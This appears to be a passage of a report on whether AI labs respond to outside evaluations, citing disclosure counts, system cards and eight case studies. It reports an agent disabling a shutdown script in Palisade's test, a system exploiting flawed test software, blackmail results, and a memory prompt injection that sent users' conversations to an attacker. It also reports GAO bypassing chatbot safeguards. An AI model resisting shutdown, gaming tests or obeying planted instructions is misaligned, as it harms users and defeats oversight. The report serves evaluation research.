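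These reviews can help a team anticipate questions, but they are a poor guide to what decides an outcome. Reviewers may request an extra experiment but recommend acceptance without it, or reject a paper because it didn't interest them and then list its missing details. They also disagree a great deal. When NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees in 2021, the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. With that much chance involved, a team can't tell from one acceptance whether its preregistration made the difference.

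An experiment like Huber and colleagues' could measure this for AI evaluations. Researchers could prepare several versions of one real evaluation report, for example with and without a link to full transcripts, a registered plan or a reply from the lab. They would send each reviewer a randomly chosen version and compare the recommendations. If a practice changed the rejection rate as much as hiding the junior author's name did, from 65% to 48%, about 130 reviewers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a change from 50% to 40% with the same probability would take about 385 per version. Finding that many qualified reviewers would be difficult, since Huber and colleagues had to invite thousands of people to test a single paper.

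## Which outside results do labs cite or act on?

Only the lab can change the model that an outside team tested. Outsiders learn about such changes mainly from what labs choose to publish, so they miss any that a lab doesn't disclose.

### How often labs document a fix

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts the public responses to outside tests of leading models. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

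The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the labs' own published safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They found a specific and proportionate public response from the company for 25 of those 179 and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

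To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly which finding prompted it. Suppose a small team reports that a flight-booking agent pays for tickets without asking the customer to confirm (a made-up example). Going by that definition, the lab's possible reactions would count as follows:

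| What the lab does | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Adds a confirmation step and credits the team | Yes, if the step is enough to deal with the problem |
| Adds the same step without mentioning the team | No |
| Retrains the model and announces nothing | No |
| Publishes a detailed rebuttal | No |
| Adds the team's test to its next system card | No |

A lab that took the finding seriously could end up in any of these rows. Google DeepMind's rebuilt version of the shutdown test belongs in the fourth row because it explains the behaviour better but doesn't mitigate it.

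A lab may also have acted on a result without saying so publicly, since some findings reach it privately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators who work inside labs, assumes that they would share their full findings with the developer's staff before publishing, as METR has done in pilots. The lab could then fix a problem before anyone else heard of it. Under one of the proposal's disclosure options, the evaluators would publish only the company's name and the purpose and dates of the review, so readers couldn't tell what they found or whether the lab dealt with it.

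Other findings may never reach the lab. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when a flaw affects several. A lab may also have read a finding and reasonably concluded that it was wrong. Labs had only a few months to respond to reports from summer 2026 before the count came out.

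The count can also be too high, because a lab may credit a team for a change it had already planned, or a documented fix may not work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

The 86% is therefore a good measure of how rarely outsiders can confirm that a lab acted, but a poor estimate of how rarely labs act. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude only that there is little public evidence of labs responding consistently in ways that others can attribute and verify. The figure also combines government institutes with academics and evaluation organisations, so it isn't an estimate for small teams.

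A small team can look for an unannounced fix by rerunning its test on later models. Suppose the old flight-booking agent skipped confirmation in 30 of 100 runs and the new one skips it in 2. The behavior has changed, but possibly only because the new model is better at the whole task. If the new agent still fails 28 times on a reworded version of the test, the lab may have trained on the published prompt without fixing the underlying problem. The team needs to write the reworded version in advance and keep it private.

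### What gets into a system card

Labs cite outside work most visibly in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some developers fund an evaluator whose work they cite.

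These evaluators also get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. But the map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it would miss an outside test that influenced a lab without appearing in its system card.

Labs publish a system card with each model, but a small team with an ordinary paid account can't start testing the model until it is released, so the team's results come too late for that card. The lab could cite them in the next model's card, but by then it has newer results of its own. The team has a better chance of appearing in that next card if it produces a test that the lab can run again.

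Testing after release gives a team more freedom to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval once a model is public, as long as they tested the released version.

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed commercial and non-profit developers about tests of bias, privacy, environmental costs and other social effects. The interviews give some idea of how developers decide what to report. The researchers also scored 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. Developers' own reporting was sparse, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

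Only the developer can provide some information, such as where the training data came from, what the training cost and who moderated the content. In the interviews, developers indicated that they often give such disclosures low priority unless these help a product gain customers or a regulation requires them. Labs may treat outside results differently, but the interviews suggest that a small team will find it easier to interest a lab in a result that the lab's customers or regulators are likely to ask about.

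### Eight results and what the labs did

Andon Labs, a start-up, published Vending-Bench in early 2025 in a two-author paper. The test measures how much money an AI agent makes running a simulated vending machine business, where it orders stock and sets prices. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it advertised the model's first place on the second version of the test.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists it and METR's time horizon among the outside evaluations that supplemented OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5. SecureBio partners with AI labs, so it is a borderline case of a small independent team.

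The clearest example of a fix followed a report by one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. In 2024 he found that a malicious web page or document could plant false information in ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next. OpenAI closed his first report, treating the problem as a safety issue rather than a security flaw. He then built a demonstration in which a planted memory made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to his server, and OpenAI issued a partial fix.

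| Result | Practices behind it | Visible response from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Repeated runs and transcript excerpts | Adoption: Google reported a score on the second version at a launch |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Questions kept out of public view | Adoption: OpenAI used it for GPT-5 |
| Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory | Private report with a working demonstration | Partial fix, after the second report |
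| Outsiders' reruns of Sakana AI's programs for graphics chips | A check on released code that anyone could repeat | Public acknowledgement that the system had exploited a flaw in the test software |
| Palisade's shutdown test | Code, full transcripts and follow-up tests of critics' objections | Public reply from Google DeepMind; no known fix |
| Palisade's chess test | Third-party logs and a shared data repository | A mention by the head of Google DeepMind; no known fix |
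| Gemini 3 Pro reproducing the BIG-bench canary string | A prompt that anyone could repeat | Confirmation that Google doesn't filter on canary strings; no known change |
| Zhang's test of unfamiliar physics | Preregistration, with a hash and locked scoring scripts | None known |

These eight cases were hand-picked and favour well-known results, so they can't show that any practice causes a lab to respond. The results also differ in too many other ways. For example, Zhang's study has the most thorough preregistration in the table and no known reply, but a model that misunderstands an imaginary world's physics poses no danger and gives a lab nothing urgent to fix.

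Still, both tests that labs adopted can score any new model, whereas Palisade's results describe how particular models behaved in particular situations. Neither test depended on the public being able to check everything. The virology questions are not published, but a lab that runs the test can judge them for itself.

### Other explanations for uptake

Labs may adopt a test mainly because it is easy to run. They can put a score in a launch table without further argument, but someone has to read and interpret a transcript of an agent disabling a shutdown script. Releasing code is good practice, and it also makes a test easier to use because the lab doesn't have to rebuild it. If labs adopt more tests with public code, they could be doing so because the code makes the results more believable or just because it saves an engineer a week of work.

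A score can also be good publicity, so Google had a commercial reason to mention a test on which its model came first. A shutdown test offers much less publicity, since the best possible outcome is that nothing happens. This fits what developers said in the interviews about product adoption.

Severity alone doesn't seem to be enough to make labs act. All 179 findings in the Belfer Center's main count met the criteria for significant risk, yet most had no documented mitigation. Without the mitigation rate for milder findings, we can't tell how much severity helps. Rehberger's experience suggests that labs may respond when they are shown how severe a problem is. His second report covered much the same weakness as his first, but it showed private conversations arriving on an attacker's server.

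Press coverage may get labs to respond to a result more reliably than it gets them to fix the problem. In its appeal to donors, Palisade Research lists coverage of its work in Time, Nature and many other outlets. It adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, referred to the shutdown result in a New York Times article, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, mentioned the chess result on a podcast. The appeal includes no example of a lab changing a model, though an organisation asking for money would have had good reason to give one if it knew of any.

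Palisade's results have also reached politicians and campaigners. Representative Scott Perry cited them by name in a US House hearing. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a writer at the campaign group ControlAI reports that the group now rarely mentions evaluation organisations and tends to use Palisade's shutdown report or Anthropic's blackmail results instead. A small team can therefore have more influence on public debate with some audiences than a better-connected evaluator.

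That influence seldom leads to rules. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 14% of significant-risk findings that had a documented company response, because the two figures use different definitions and sets of findings. A lab may have to delay a product to fix a problem, whereas a politician can cite a result in a hearing with very little effort.

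Political pressure can influence what labs do even without a particular test result. When OpenAI signed agreements to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems, it linked the plan to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro notes that the agreements followed the Hugging Face break-in and came in the same week that California sued the company. Better evaluation methods may have helped the four firms get selected, but they don't explain why OpenAI expanded outside access when it did.

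### Access, ties and authority

When labs cite an outside team, prior access is probably the hardest explanation to separate from good practice. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels its evaluation reports by whether the developer took part. Of the six METR published from mid-April 2025 to September 2026, five were partnerships, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The sixth had no company involvement and covers models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If OpenAI and Anthropic cite METR more often than they cite an unknown team, the reason could be its methods, its early access or the working relationship that came with the access.

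Personal ties could also matter. A researcher who knows someone at a lab can ask a question directly, while a stranger has to use a reporting form. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The concentrated funding in system cards could reflect a network of people who know each other or a shortage of organisations that can do the work, and the available evidence isn't enough to distinguish between them.

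An official body can get replies from labs without having ties to them or special access. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they bypassed the safeguards on all four, with less than 12 hours of testing on each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack.

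Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all sent written responses. OpenAI asked where certain details in the attack plans had come from, because GAO's investigators had combined the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic pointed out that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests couldn't support comparisons between platforms, and GAO agreed. GAO had also withheld its prompts and the methods it used to get past the safeguards.

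Much of GAO's evidence was hard for an outsider to check by the standards that small teams try to meet. GAO still received four replies, probably because a senator had requested the audit and Congress could act on it. Two unknown researchers with the same evidence might well have received none. Still, a small team should expect the same objections from a lab that does reply. The team can prepare by reporting the number of trials beside every rate and marking which parts of a harmful plan the model supplied.

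### What labs say they want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading labs, describes how its members use a different kind of outsider in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). These assessors can confirm that a lab ran its own tests properly, examine the same safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the lab lacks.

According to the Forum, effective assessments share five features: independent judgement, technical rigour, clear methodology, relevant expertise, and recommendations the developer can act on. Released code and a good effort report help a small team show rigour and clear methodology. Preregistration and canary strings aren't on the list, though a team could argue both contribute to rigour.

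The Forum also says that when assessors can't rerun everything, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Repeat tests often reveal mistakes in the original setup, biased scoring or sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. The Forum is describing outsiders who repeat a lab's tests, but a lab could find the same faults by repeating a small team's test.

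The Forum says reviews of methods are most valuable early, when the lab can still change its tests. This works against teams with public accounts, because they usually don't learn what the lab did until they read the system card.

OpenAI asks outside assessors for specialised expertise, stable funding and rigorous methods. It requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements and offers to pay all of them, in money or free model use, although some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. A small team may be able to show expertise and rigour in its published work, but it can't easily show stable funding. Even Palisade had only about seven months of money left when it appealed to donors in December 2025.

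OpenAI gives one detailed example of outsiders changing its work. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. This was too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, so OpenAI invited outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. It then changed parts of the process, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

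This is a much fuller response than any small team in the table received. But the documented change was to OpenAI's testing, not to the model's safeguards or release, so on its own it wouldn't count as a mitigation under the Belfer Center's definition. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its release decisions, but its account doesn't describe any release it delayed or restricted because of one.

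Stein-Perlman writes at AI Lab Watch that he doesn't expect the results of labs' own tests to have much effect on safeguards or release decisions in practice. If he is right, a lab that doesn't respond to a small team may be reluctant to act on any evaluation, including its own, and better evidence from the team would do little to change that.

There are also reasons to test labs' models beyond what the labs want from assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that working on their terms narrows its purpose to what developers find useful. For example, a lab may have little use for a finding that its model reproduces a canary string, but other researchers need to know this before they trust the model's scores.

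A team that wants the lab to act can make its result easier to answer by borrowing the format of the gpt-oss review. It could send a short numbered list of recommendations, each linked to the transcripts that support it, and ask the lab to state publicly which ones it accepts and why it rejects the rest. If the lab later fixes a problem, it can easily credit the finding by number, and readers can check the fix against the original runs.
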